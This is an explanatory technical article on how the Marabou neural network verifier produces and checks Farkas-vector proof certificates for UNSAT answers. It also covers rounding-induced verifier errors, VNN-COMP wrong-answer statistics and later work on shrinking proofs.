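# Proof production and trustworthy results in the Marabou neural network verifier

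## What a neural network verifier claims, and how it can be wrong

Marabou is an open-source neural network verifier, a program that decides whether a neural network can ever break a stated rule. It reasons about every input in a given range at once, whereas a test tries only some inputs. Since 2022, Marabou has also been able to write a proof when it concludes that no violation exists, so that a separate, simpler program can check the conclusion. Isac, Barrett and colleagues introduced this feature in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) because verifiers had already made mistakes and users had no way to check a finding of no violation, the answer that matters most for safety.

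Marabou grew out of Reluplex, a verifier that Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues published in 2017. Marabou followed in 2019 and version 2.0 in 2024. Barrett's group at Stanford University, home of the Center for Automated Reasoning (Centaur), and Katz's group at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem do most of the work on it. Omri Isac, who led the work on proofs, is also in Jerusalem. Their co-author Min Zhang is at East China Normal University.

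### A query and its two answers

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Researchers have trained 45 small neural networks to issue its turn advisories. Each network has 300 neurons in six layers and takes five inputs that describe the encounter with another aircraft, such as its distance and direction. The network outputs a score for each of five possible advisories, and the system picks the advisory with the lowest score. One of the properties that the Reluplex paper set for these networks is that "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft.

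To check this, a user gives the verifier a query consisting of a network, a range of inputs (here, all the encounters that count as "directly ahead and approaching") and a description of the bad outputs ("clear of conflict" scores lowest). The verifier answers SAT, for satisfiable, if some input in the range produces a bad output, and UNSAT, the desired answer, if none does. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 queries, because four of its ten properties are posed for all 45 networks and the other six for a single network each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers settled all of them, with 139 UNSAT and 47 SAT.

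Each neuron in such a network takes a weighted sum of earlier values, which is a linear equation. Except in the last layer, it then applies the function ReLU, or max(x, 0). A ReLU is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. The linear equations alone would be easy to solve, but the ReLUs make the problem NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every query.

Isac and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a toy network with two inputs, two ReLU neurons in a row and one output:

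$$b_1 = x_1 - x_2,\quad f_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_1),\quad b_2 = -2f_1,\quad f_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b_2),\quad y = f_2$$

The query is whether any input with $x_1$ between 2 and 3 and $x_2$ between −1 and 1 gives an output $y$ between 0.25 and 0.5.

Marabou first sets the ReLUs aside and gives the equations and bounds to Simplex, an algorithm that decides whether a set of linear equations and bounds has a solution. Simplex keeps a trial assignment that satisfies the equations, and rearranges the equations step by step until the bounds also hold or an equation implies that some variable cannot stay within its bounds. In the toy query, Simplex can immediately find a solution, such as $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$, $b_1 = 1$, $f_1 = 0$, $b_2 = 0$ and $f_2 = y = 0.25$. But the network cannot produce these values, because ReLU(1) is 1 and the assignment has $f_1 = 0$.

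So Marabou makes a case split, which divides the query in two by fixing one ReLU as inactive in one half and active in the other.

- If the first ReLU is inactive, $b_1$ must be at most 0. But $x_1 - x_2$ is at least 2 − 1 = 1, a contradiction.
- If it is active, then $f_1 = b_1 \geq 1$, so $b_2 \leq -2$. Simplex still finds a solution here, and Marabou splits on the second ReLU.
  - Inactive means $f_2 = 0$, but the query requires at least 0.25.
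  - Active means $b_2 \geq 0$, but $b_2$ is at most −2.

Every branch ends in a contradiction, so the answer is UNSAT. With 300 ReLUs the tree could have $2^{300}$ branches, and much of the work in building a verifier goes into avoiding them. Bound tightening helps a lot by deducing a narrower range for a variable from the equations and the ranges of the other variables. In the toy query, the equation for $b_1$ already forces $b_1$ to be at least 1, which rules out the inactive case without a split.

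A SAT answer comes with a counterexample, a concrete bad input that anyone can check by running it through the network, however buggy the verifier is. An UNSAT answer on its own gives the user nothing to check. The verifier may have made thousands of case splits and rearranged many equations to reach it, but the user sees none of that work. Running more tests doesn't help much either, since a bad input could still lie somewhere between a million harmless ones. The user has to trust that the verifier is sound, meaning that it never answers UNSAT when a bad input exists.

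### Where a false UNSAT can come from

One cause of wrong results is an ordinary bug. Verifiers are large programs with many optimisations, and a mistake in any step that discards branches can make the verifier discard one that contains a counterexample.

Rounding inside the verifier can also cause wrong results, even when the code does what its programmers intended. For speed, most verifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which approximates real numbers by rounding. Suppose a variable must equal 0.1 + 0.2 and be at most 0.3. In exact arithmetic, 0.3 satisfies both conditions. In the usual double-precision arithmetic, however, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, so a naive comparison finds a contradiction. Solvers allow small tolerances in such comparisons, which fixes this example but can cause other errors. Small errors can also grow, because simplex repeatedly adds multiples of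 equations to one another.

Rounding in the running network can make an UNSAT result wrong for the device even if the verifier made no mistake. The verifier analysed a function on exact real numbers, but the aircraft or phone runs a floating-point approximation of that function, which depends on the hardware and on the order in which the software adds numbers.

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) is the best-known demonstration that rounding matters in practice. Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify, a verifier that passes its queries to the commercial optimisation solver Gurobi. They trained two small image classifiers, one on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). The property was robustness, meaning that no change smaller than a fixed size may alter an image's classification. They then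 ran each network in five implementations from the PyTorch library, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics card, all of which would compute the same function in exact arithmetic.

With 32 images per dataset, there were 320 cases. In 82 of them (16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR10), Jia and Rinard found an image within the permitted change that the running network misclassified, although MIPVerify had answered that no such image existed. Every implementation failed in at least 8 of its 64 cases, and the worst, a graphics-card method that trades accuracy for speed, failed in 32.

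The experiment deliberately used images close to the edge of what MIPVerify would accept as robust, where a tiny numerical difference decides the outcome, so these figures are not an everyday error rate. But the experiment shows that someone who can choose the inputs can find failures inside a range that a verifier has declared safe, which is a serious problem for a safety claim.

The experiment also mixes the two kinds of rounding. Gurobi computes in double precision, so MIPVerify may have been wrong about the exact function, or it may have been right and the misclassification arose only in the running code. The experiment tested only whether the running code misclassified the image, so it can't show which happened in each of the 82 cases. The number of cases ranged from 8 to 32 across the five implementations, although MIPVerify's answers were the same for all of them, which suggests that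 the running code contributes a good deal. This matters for Marabou because its proofs concern the exact function and so can expose only the verifier's errors.

Coarser verifiers were partly protected. CROWN, which overestimates the range of possible outputs and may return no answer, confirmed robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and for none of the edge cases that MIPVerify had accepted. But when Jia and Rinard could also design the network, they made CROWN incorrectly report robustness too, on all five implementations. This is a realistic risk for anyone who verifies a network from a stranger. Jia and Rinard also cite earlier benchmark runs in which MIPVerify and Reluplex, Marabou's predecessor, occasionally gave incorrect results without any deliberate attempt to cause them.

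### Wrong answers in competition

The broadest record of wrong answers comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that has run verifiers on shared sets of queries since 2020. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. For most queries, nobody knows the correct answer, so when two tools disagree, the one that answered SAT has to produce a valid counterexample. The UNSAT answers to that query count as wrong only if a tool does so, which means that a false UNSAT goes undetected unless another tool finds a counterexample. The published totals of wrong answers also include SAT answers with a missing or invalid counterexample, so they are not counts of false UNSATs alone.

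Marabou came third of eight tools in the 2024 competition, but the version entered was unsound on one benchmark, according to a footnote in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024). The team behind a rival verifier, α,β-CROWN, discovered the problem. The benchmark used vision transformers, image classifiers that contain more complicated functions than ReLU. For these networks, Marabou tightened the bounds itself and then passed the query to Gurobi, which could report "Infeasible" on queries where one would expect counterexamples. The Marabou team was still investigating when the report appeared. The fault may have been in the translation for Gurobi or in Gurobi's arithmetic; it is unclear from the footnote which. The proofs of 2022 would not have caught it, because they cover only functions made of straight pieces,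 such as ReLU, and these networks also use softmax, which is curved.

Marabou did not enter in 2025 or 2026. Seven other tools competed in both years, and the table shows their wrong answers in the main track.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance of 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
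| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that, because of rounding, some counterexamples broke the property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored everything twice and reported the results in two columns. For one, they accepted a counterexample only if it broke the property exactly on the evaluation machine. For the other, they allowed a deviation of one millionth.

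The total rises from 62 to 495. All 433 additional errors are UNSAT answers, since the number of accepted SAT answers doesn't change and each tool's UNSAT count falls by exactly as much as its error count grows. SobolBox accounts for 382 of them. It samples the network instead of attempting a proof, and its own description calls its UNSAT results "high-confidence but unsound". The other 51 come from four other tools, one of which (NNV) also has a probabilistic method for larger networks.

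Some of those 51 answers may be false. But Ladner and colleagues point out that loosening the constraints can turn an UNSAT query into a SAT one, so both tools in a dispute could be right, each about a slightly different query. The organisers tightened the rule for 2026, so that a counterexample can overturn an UNSAT answer only if it satisfies the query exactly in one fixed version of the software that runs the network. They concede that this makes the verdict reproducible but still dependent on rounding, because the reference run also uses floating-point arithmetic.

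Under that rule, eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 edition gave a total of 1,135 wrong answers. Agate, a newcomer, gave 955 of them, and its author reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. This was an ordinary bug but a fairly harmless one, because anyone who runs an invalid counterexample can see that it fails. The reports don't trace any false UNSAT to a specific line of code, so the competition offers less direct evidence about bugs than about rounding.

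Even on ACAS Xu, tools other than Agate still make mistakes. ACT got three of the 186 queries wrong, and nnenum got one. Seven other tools found valid counterexamples for the query nnenum got wrong, but the published table doesn't show whether nnenum falsely reported UNSAT or gave an invalid counterexample.

### Queries with known answers

The obvious remedy is to test verifiers on queries whose answers are known in advance. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built one such set, SAT ReLU, by translating 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random logic formulas into small networks. In 2026 four tools answered all 100 queries correctly. CORA answered 99 correctly and was wrong on one query that does have a bad input.

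The α,β-CROWN team built SoundnessBench with counterexamples planted in some of the queries, chosen so that the usual search methods tend to miss them. If a verifier answers UNSAT on one of those queries, the answer is known to be wrong even if no other verifier finds the counterexample. The 2026 version has 60 queries on two networks. α,β-CROWN answered 59 correctly and got one wrong, while NeuralSAT got eight wrong. CORA found none of the planted counterexamples but gave no wrong answers. It returned 14 correct UNSATs and left the rest open, as a sound tool should when it can't decide.

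The vision transformer benchmark has no planted counterexamples, and its designers filtered out most queries on which an attack succeeds. They warn that it may therefore fail to reveal unsoundness. In 2026 ACT answered UNSAT on all 200 of its queries and took first place on the benchmark, while α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, answered 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT's answers all count as correct. They may well be correct, but a program that always answered UNSAT would have earned the same score. On another benchmark that year, ACT wrongly answered seven of the eight queries with known bad inputs.

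Agreement among tools is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an error in a shared component can make several tools give the same wrong answer. Six of the thirteen entrants in 2026 use Gurobi, at least as an option. The AI system Claude Code wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck, for its developers over two months. Vibecheck settled 3,108 queries in the main track, and nobody caught it giving a wrong answer. That record is impressive, but it would not show errors that rivals missed.

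A proof would let the user check each UNSAT answer directly, regardless of who or what wrote the verifier. The organisers of both the 2025 and 2026 editions say their longer-term goal is to require a proof with every UNSAT answer.

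## How a certificate proves that no bad input exists

Marabou's proofs follow its search, because an UNSAT answer covers infinitely many inputs and a proof can't go through them one at a time. Case splits cut the query into pieces that can be shown to be impossible using only the linear equations and bounds. For each piece, Isac and colleagues record a list of numbers that proves it impossible, and they arrange the pieces in a tree to show that none is missing. The resulting file is the proof certificate, and a separate program, the proof checker, accepts or rejects it.

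### One equation that cannot hold

The linear part of a query has the form

$$A\cdot V = 0,\qquad l \le V \le u$$

Here $V$ lists the $n$ variables: the inputs, the outputs, and the values before and after each ReLU. Each of the $m$ rows of the matrix $A$ holds the coefficients of one equation, and $l$ and $u$ hold the lower and upper bounds. If a neuron adds a constant, an extra variable with equal lower and upper bounds can represent that constant.

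Isac and colleagues adapted a classical result about linear systems, Farkas' lemma, to this form. In their version, exactly one of the following is true:

- Some $V$ satisfies all the equations and bounds.
- There is a vector $w$ of $m$ multipliers, one per equation, such that $w^\intercal \cdot A \cdot V$ is negative for every $V$ within the bounds.

Such a $w$ is a Farkas vector. To check one, multiply each equation by its multiplier and add up the results. This gives a single equation, $c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n = 0$. Then make the left-hand side as large as the bounds allow, by setting each variable with a positive coefficient to its upper bound and each variable with a negative coefficient to its lower bound. The vector is valid if even this maximum is below zero:

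$$\sum_{c_i>0} c_i\,u(x_i) + \sum_{c_i<0} c_i\,l(x_i) < 0$$

This rules out a solution. A solution would satisfy every original equation, and therefore any sum of their multiples, so the left-hand side would equal zero. But the left-hand side is below zero for all values within the bounds.

The argument works for any $w$, however the verifier found it. A bug or a rounding error in the search may produce a useless vector, but a vector that passes the check is a valid proof, as long as the check's arithmetic is correct.

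The lemma's other half, that a suitable $w$ exists whenever there is no solution, is harder to prove. Simplex can construct this $w$. Without this half, the verifier would reach correct UNSAT answers for which it couldn't produce a certificate. The checker doesn't depend on it, so *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) includes a computer-verified proof of only the easier half.

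### The toy query, leaf by leaf

The toy query asks whether $y$ can lie in [0.25, 0.5] when $x_1$ is in [2, 3] and $x_2$ in [−1, 1]. Each $b$ is the input of a ReLU, and the $f$ with the same number is its output. With everything on one side, the network's three linear equations are

$$x_1 - x_2 - b_1 = 0,\qquad -2f_1 - b_2 = 0,\qquad f_2 - y = 0$$

The search first splits on the first ReLU, and the active case adds a fourth equation, $b_1 - f_1 = 0$. Within that case, the search splits on the second ReLU, whose active case adds a fifth equation, $b_2 - f_2 = 0$. The proof tree therefore has three leaves.

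In the leaf where the first ReLU is inactive, the split adds the bounds $b_1 \le 0$ and $f_1 = 0$. The Farkas vector is (−1, 0, 0), which takes the first equation times −1:

$$-x_1 + x_2 + b_1 = 0$$

The left-hand side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so it can't be zero.

In the leaf where the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, the split sets $f_2$ to 0. But $f_2$ equals $y$, which must be at least 0.25. Isac and colleagues give $f_2$ the same range as $y$ from the start, so $f_2$ now has a lower bound of 0.25 and an upper bound of 0, and the certificate is just the name of that variable. The vector $w$ = (0, 0, 1, 0) would also work, because it selects the third equation, whose left side is at most 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 and so cannot equal 0.

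The leaf where both ReLUs are active has all five equations and the bound $b_2 \ge 0$. Its vector is $w$ = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), which uses three of the equations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
-2\,(x_1 - x_2 - b_1) &= -2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2b_1\\
1\,(-2f_1 - b_2) &= -2f_1 - b_2\\
-2\,(b_1 - f_1) &= -2b_1 + 2f_1
\end{aligned}
$$

$b_1$ and $f_1$ cancel in the sum, leaving $-2x_1 + 2x_2 - b_2 = 0$. The left-hand side is at most −2·2 + 2·1 − 0 = −2.

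(Isac and colleagues also assume that $b_1$ is at most 0.5. This already contradicts $x_1 - x_2 \ge 1$, so strictly speaking their query needs no splits at all. None of the three leaf proofs uses the extra bound, and the example works without it.)

The proof at the last leaf can tolerate some rounding error in $w$. Suppose the first multiplier were −2.01 instead of −2. Then $b_1$ would no longer cancel, and the combined equation would contain an extra $0.01b_1$. The input ranges imply that $b_1$ is at most 4, so the maximum would be −4.02 + 2.01 + 0.04 = −1.97, which is still negative, so the proof would still hold. An error of the same size could invalidate a proof whose maximum was only just below zero, or one in which the leftover variable had very wide bounds.

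### Building the vectors during the search

Simplex adds multiples of equations to one another, so every equation it reaches is a combination of the original ones, including the one that reveals a contradiction. In the leaf with both ReLUs active, that equation is $b_2 = -2x_1 + 2x_2$, with the trial values $x_1 = 2$, $x_2 = 1$ and $b_2 = -2$. Simplex needs to raise $b_2$ to 0, but $x_1$ is already at its lower bound and $x_2$ is at its upper bound. The multipliers that produced this equation form the Farkas vector.

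The simplex algorithm provides the multipliers directly. If each original equation has its own extra variable, that variable's coefficient in any later equation is the multiplier of that original equation.

Bound tightening makes this more complicated, because the bounds that finally clash may rest on a long chain of earlier deductions. Given an equation $x_i = \sum_j c_j x_j$, the verifier can compute a new upper bound for $x_i$:

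$$u'(x_i) = \sum_{c_j>0} c_j\,u'(x_j) + \sum_{c_j<0} c_j\,l'(x_j)$$

The primes mark current bounds, which the verifier may have deduced. It can make many thousands of these deductions in a single run. Storing a separate proof for each would use a lot of memory, much of it for bounds that aren't used in the final contradiction.

So Isac and colleagues store just two vectors per variable, $p_u(x_i)$ for its current upper bound and $p_l(x_i)$ for its current lower bound. Both start as all zeros, which means that the bound needs no justification because it is part of the query. Whenever the verifier tightens an upper bound with an equation $e$, it also updates the vector:

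$$p_u(x_i) := \sum_{c_j>0} c_j\,p_u(x_j) + \sum_{c_j<0} c_j\,p_l(x_j) + \mathrm{coef}(e)$$

where $\mathrm{coef}(e)$ holds the multipliers that produce $e$ from the original equations. Apart from that last term, this is the formula for the bound with vectors in place of numbers. The rule for lower bounds swaps $u$ and $l$. In the toy query with both ReLUs active, three tightenings lead to the contradiction:

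| New bound | Equation used | Vector stored for the bound |
|---|---|---|
| $b_1 \ge 2 - 1 = 1$ | $b_1 = x_1 - x_2$ | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| $f_1 \ge 1$ | $f_1 = b_1$ | (1, 0, 0, 1, 0) |
| $b_2 \le -2 \cdot 1 = -2$ | $b_2 = -2f_1$ | −2·(1, 0, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) = (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0) |

The verifier derived the bound on $f_1$ from the bound on $b_1$, but the stored vector justifies it directly from the input ranges. The vector combines the first and fourth equations into $f_1 = x_1 - x_2$, which is at least 1 for all inputs in those ranges. Isac and colleagues prove by induction that every stored vector justifies its bound from the original bounds, because each update preserves this property.

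When the upper bound of a variable $x_i$ falls below its lower bound, the verifier subtracts the lower bound's vector from the upper bound's, $w = p_u(x_i) - p_l(x_i)$. The maximum of the resulting equation is at most the upper bound minus the lower bound, which is negative. Here the lower bound $b_2 \ge 0$ comes from the split and its vector is zero, so $w$ equals the upper bound's vector, (−2, 1, 0, −2, 0), and the equation's maximum is −2.

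This scheme stores $2n$ vectors of $m$ numbers each, so storage is of order $n \cdot m$. The toy query has seven variables and five equations, so it needs 70 numbers. This total stays the same however many tightenings occur, because each new vector overwrites an old one.

When a case split adds new bounds, the verifier treats them as given from then on and assigns them vectors of zeros. The vectors for all other bounds carry over, since a split can only narrow the ranges they depend on. For example, suppose a vector proves that a variable is at most $u(x) - l(z)$. With $u(x) = 4$ and $l(z) = 1$, this gives an upper bound of 3. If a split lowers $u(x)$ to 2, the same vector proves an upper bound of 1, which is stronger than the verifier needs.

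### Deductions that rely on the ReLU

Some useful deductions don't follow from the equations. If $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b)$ and $f$ is at most 5, then $b$ is at most 5, because the output of a ReLU is never smaller than its input. But until a split makes that ReLU active, there may be no equation connecting $f$ and $b$. The values $b = 7$ and $f = 5$ may then satisfy the linear part of the query, and if they do, no Farkas vector can exclude them.

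Isac and colleagues therefore record such a deduction as a lemma. It contains the new bound ($b \le 5$), a Farkas vector for the bound that led to it ($f \le 5$) and the name of the rule that connects them. The authors of the verifier and the checker have to agree on the list of rules beforehand. For ReLU there are five:

| Known bound | Deduced bound |
|---|---|
| $f \ge p$, with $p$ positive | $b \ge p$ |
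| $b \ge p$, with $p$ positive | $f \ge p$ |
| $f \le q$ | $b \le q$ |
| $b \le q$, with $q$ zero or negative | $f \le 0$ |
| $b \le q$, with $q$ positive | $f \le q$ |

*PICID* (2025), a later paper about Marabou, explains that Marabou can translate a lemma into Alethe, a proof format for SMT solvers (general-purpose programs for logical formulas that include arithmetic). The translation keeps the same two-part structure, first proving the known bound and then stating the rule explicitly.

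The verifier treats a lemma's bound as given at the node where the lemma appears and at every node below it, so later vectors can use the bound. This can make splits unnecessary. In the toy query, the first equation gives $b_1 \ge 1$, so $f_1 \ge 1$ by a lemma. The second equation gives $b_2 \le -2$, so $f_2 \le 0$ by another lemma. This contradicts $y \ge 0.25$, since the vector (0, 0, 1) gives a maximum of −0.25. A single node with two lemmas replaces the three-leaf tree.

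*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) completes the same kind of proof for a slightly larger network, using two lemmas and no splits. Its encoding also gives each ReLU an extra variable for the difference $f - b$, which is never negative. A split then changes only bounds and adds no equations, so all vectors keep the same length. The extra variable also makes $f \ge b$ follow from the linear part, and so do two of the five rules (from $b \ge p$ to $f \ge p$, and from $f \le q$ to $b \le q$). The other three still depend on the ReLU itself.

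Lemmas accumulate, unlike ordinary tightenings, because Marabou keeps a separate vector for each lemma. Many are irrelevant to the final contradiction, and later versions of Marabou can remove them.

### From the root to the leaves

Marabou builds the tree as it searches. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), it adds nodes at each case split and generates a vector each time it learns a lemma or finds a subquery to be UNSAT. The checker then works through the finished tree:

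1. It reads the original query and confirms that the root of the tree has the same equations, bounds and ReLUs.
2. At each split, it confirms that the children are the inactive and the active case of one ReLU in the query.
3. On entering a child, it adds the bounds and any equation that belong to that case.
4. It goes through the node's lemmas in order. For each one, it checks the vector for the known bound, confirms that the rule is on the agreed list, and only then adds the deduced bound.
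5. At a leaf, it forms the combined equation and confirms that the maximum is below zero. If the leaf names a variable instead, it confirms that the variable's lower bound is above its upper bound.

If a check fails, the user gets a warning, although an exact SMT solver can sometimes repair a faulty leaf.

A certificate that passes proves UNSAT because a bad input would lead to a contradiction. Running such an input through the network would give values that satisfy every constraint at the root. They would also satisfy every lemma, because the lemma rules hold for any ReLU. At each split, the ReLU's input $b$ is either at most zero or at least zero, so the values would fit at least one of the two children. Following the children that fit leads to a leaf, where the values would solve a set of equations and bounds that has no solution.

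This argument depends on step 2 as much as on the Farkas vectors. Suppose a bug made the verifier skip the case in which both toy ReLUs are active. The other two leaves would still have valid proofs, so the checker would detect the error only because a child is missing.

Checking is simpler than searching because the verifier has already chosen which ReLUs to split on, which equations to combine and which bounds to tighten. For each leaf, the checker multiplies one vector by one matrix and adds up the result. Much of the verifier's code is there to make good choices, and the checker contains none of that code. As Desmartin and colleagues point out, it doesn't perform the solver's matrix manipulations or use its splitting heuristics.

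The checker also avoids division, using only addition, multiplication and comparison. When Simplex rearranges an equation to isolate a different variable, it divides by that variable's coefficient, and dividing by 0.0001 makes an existing rounding error 10,000 times as large. The checker's operations can still round, but a checker that keeps enough digits can avoid rounding altogether, because sums and products of the binary fractions in a computer's memory are binary fractions too. Dividing two binary fractions can give a number with no finite binary form, such as one third.

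Checking a vector takes so little computation that Marabou now does it during the search. It tests each vector before writing it to the certificate and, as *PICID* describes, marks the cases that fail so that an exact solver can handle them.

### How large a certificate can get

The proof tree records the verifier's search, and the checker has to visit every node, so its work grows with the size of the tree. Splitting on $k$ ReLUs can produce up to $2^k$ leaves, each with its own vector of up to $m$ numbers. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) says that storing the whole proof may take a lot of memory even for a small network. Bound tightening and lemmas often keep the tree far smaller than the worst case, but they can't guarantee this.

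Isac and colleagues give a reason from complexity theory to doubt that a cleverer format could keep certificates short. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly, where "short" means that the proof's length grows at most polynomially with the size of the question. Neural network verification is in NP because a bad input is a short proof of SAT. The class coNP contains the problems for which every "no" answer has such a proof.

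Neural network verification with ReLUs is also NP-complete, so a quick procedure can translate any instance of any problem in NP into a verification query with the same answer. If every UNSAT query had a short certificate, every "no" answer to a problem in NP would have one too, because the certificate for the translated query would prove that answer. NP and coNP would then be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that they are different, in which case no format can give short certificates for all UNSAT queries.

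Nobody has proved this, however. A proof that NP and coNP differ would also prove that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. That question was still open in December 2026, when Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) ranked it the biggest open problem in mathematics.

Even if the two classes differ, it follows only that some UNSAT queries have no certificates of polynomial length. Those might not be the queries that engineers ask about real networks, and their shortest certificates might still be much smaller than exponential. The exponential time hypothesis, a well-known conjecture, would have supported a stronger claim, because it implies that a standard NP-complete problem takes exponential time to solve. But OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in 2026, as Aaronson (2026) notes in *I've been drinking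 wine in my kitchen*. The exponential growth of Marabou's proof trees is therefore a known weakness of this kind of certificate, and shorter kinds may exist.

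## What benchmark runs show about the certificates

Certificates can grow exponentially in the worst case, but only experiments can show how large they get on practical queries and how often they pass the check. Isac and colleagues ran the first such experiment in 2022, on ACAS Xu. They tested the four properties that apply to all 45 networks, for a total of 180 queries, and Marabou answered UNSAT on 113.

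The certificates for these 113 answers had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 of them, or about one in 19,000. But a certificate fails if even one leaf is rejected, so the checker fully accepted only 97 of the 113 (86%). Most of the other 16 had only a few rejected leaves, but the certificate for one query had many. Isac and colleagues suspect a numerical problem in the query itself, such as very small coefficients.

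A rejected leaf could mean that Marabou had missed a bad input, or just that the Farkas vector was faulty. To determine which, cvc5, an SMT solver that calculates with exact numbers, checked the 77 rejected leaves. It confirmed that all of them were UNSAT, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou had therefore reached the right conclusion on these leaves, and only its proofs for them were wrong.

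In a later test by the developers of PICID, a verifier built on Marabou, cvc5 failed to solve any ACAS Xu query within two hours. A leaf is much easier than a full query because case splits and tightened bounds have already settled many of the ReLUs. The experiment therefore suggests using an exact solver to supplement a fast verifier, not to replace it. The verifier would handle most of the leaves, and the exact solver would repair the few that fail. If the exact solver also writes a proof, that proof can replace the faulty vector.

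Producing certificates made Marabou 5.7% slower on average. Isac and colleagues switched off the bound-tightening methods that couldn't yet produce proofs, so this figure includes the extra bookkeeping but not the speed lost by running without those methods. They left preprocessing on, although it couldn't produce proofs either.

### Smaller proofs

The 2022 design keeps even irrelevant lemmas, so its certificates for ACAS Xu contained about 302,000 vectors on average. In a later experiment with 16 GB of memory, the proof-producing Marabou ran out of memory on 57 of the 180 queries and returned UNSAT on 82. The 2022 run had returned UNSAT on 113, presumably with more memory.

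*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, which Isac and colleagues presented at a conference in January 2026, describes an algorithm that removes the unnecessary lemmas by working backwards from each leaf. If a lemma supplied a bound that the leaf's proof uses, the algorithm keeps the lemma and examines that lemma's vector in the same way, until it reaches bounds from the query or from splits. Once Marabou has finished the part of the tree below a lemma, it can delete the lemma if this search never reached it.

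Some of the remaining lemmas are unnecessary too, because a contradiction often has room to spare. The paper's example is a leaf with the equation

$$-f_1 + b_3 - 2f_2 - 4f_3 + 2y = 0$$

Each $f$ is at least 0, $y$ is at most −1, and a lemma shows that $b_3$ is at most 0. The left-hand side is therefore at most −2. Without the lemma, $b_3$ could be as large as 1 and the left-hand side would be at most −1, which is still negative, so the proof doesn't need the lemma.

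Isac and colleagues tested three variants on six benchmarks. The variant they rate best removed 37% to 82% of the vectors and cut checking time by about 30% to 88%. It made verification 7% to 20% slower on five benchmarks and slightly faster on the sixth.

Most of the saving comes from the backward search. On ACAS Xu, it alone removed 80% of the vectors and raised the number of UNSAT answers from 82 to 107. Queries no longer ran out of memory, although 29 reached the five-hour time limit. The two variants that also drop lemmas with slack produced smaller proofs but solved fewer queries, with 104 and 96 UNSAT answers.

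The exception was MaxLeaky, a benchmark built around a small wine classifier that uses two piecewise-linear functions besides ReLU. Its proofs shrank by at most 37%, and UNSAT answers fell slightly, from 163 to between 160 and 162. The algorithm has to store extra information about each lemma, which probably used more memory here than the deletions saved.

Another approach is to shrink the network before proving anything about it. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* combines Marabou with CORA, a verifier that can merge neurons whose outputs have similar ranges. In the paper's example, two neurons output exactly 0 and a third outputs a value between 0.09 and 0.11. The first two feed into the next neuron with a weight of 1 each, and the third with a weight of −5. CORA removes all three and adds an unknown number between −0.55 and −0.45 to the next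 neuron's input, which covers everything the three could have contributed.

The certificate then needs two proofs, one from Marabou that the smaller network has no bad input and another that the smaller network's possible outputs include every output of the original. If the smaller network has a bad input that the original handles correctly, CORA restores some of the detail and Marabou tries again. The paper presents this as work in progress and leaves implementation and evaluation for later, so it has no measurements of how much shorter the proofs would be.

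### Learning from dead ends

PICID uses the analysis behind proof minimization to speed up the search as well. When Marabou finds that a leaf is impossible, PICID traces the proof back to the splits it depends on. For example, in the toy query's leaf where the first ReLU is active and the second inactive, the vector (0, 0, 1, 0) selects the equation $f_2 - y = 0$. The contradiction needs only two bounds, $f_2 \le 0$ from the second split and $y \ge 0.25$ from the query. The state of the first ReLU is irrelevant, so PICID can conclude that the second ReLU must be active everywhere in the tree.

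This kind of conclusion is a clause. In a larger network, a leaf might lie below 40 splits while its proof uses only three of them. The clause then rules out that combination of three, and the verifier can skip every other branch that contains it. Some earlier verifiers also learned clauses, but they either used a naive method or ran a solver again to find which splits mattered. PICID gets this information from the proof it already has.

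PICID divides the work between two programs. CaDiCaL, a solver for formulas whose variables are true or false, stores the clauses and tracks which ReLUs are active, and Marabou does the arithmetic.

PICID writes the whole proof in the standard Alethe format, so that existing checkers can read it. Each Farkas vector becomes a proof step showing that certain equations and bounds can't all be true. For the toy leaf, this means that at least one of $f_2 - y = 0$, $f_2 \le 0$ and $y \ge 0.25$ is false. The first and third follow from the query, so a purely logical step derives that $f_2 \le 0$ is false. Further logical steps combine such clauses until they reach a contradiction.

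Alethe requires a multiplier for every bound and every equation, but Marabou's vectors contain only the multipliers for the equations. PICID calculates the bound multipliers with as many digits as it needs, so the translation adds no rounding errors. When a vector fails Marabou's own test, PICID writes a proof hole, a step marked as unproved, and a checker can still examine the rest of the proof.

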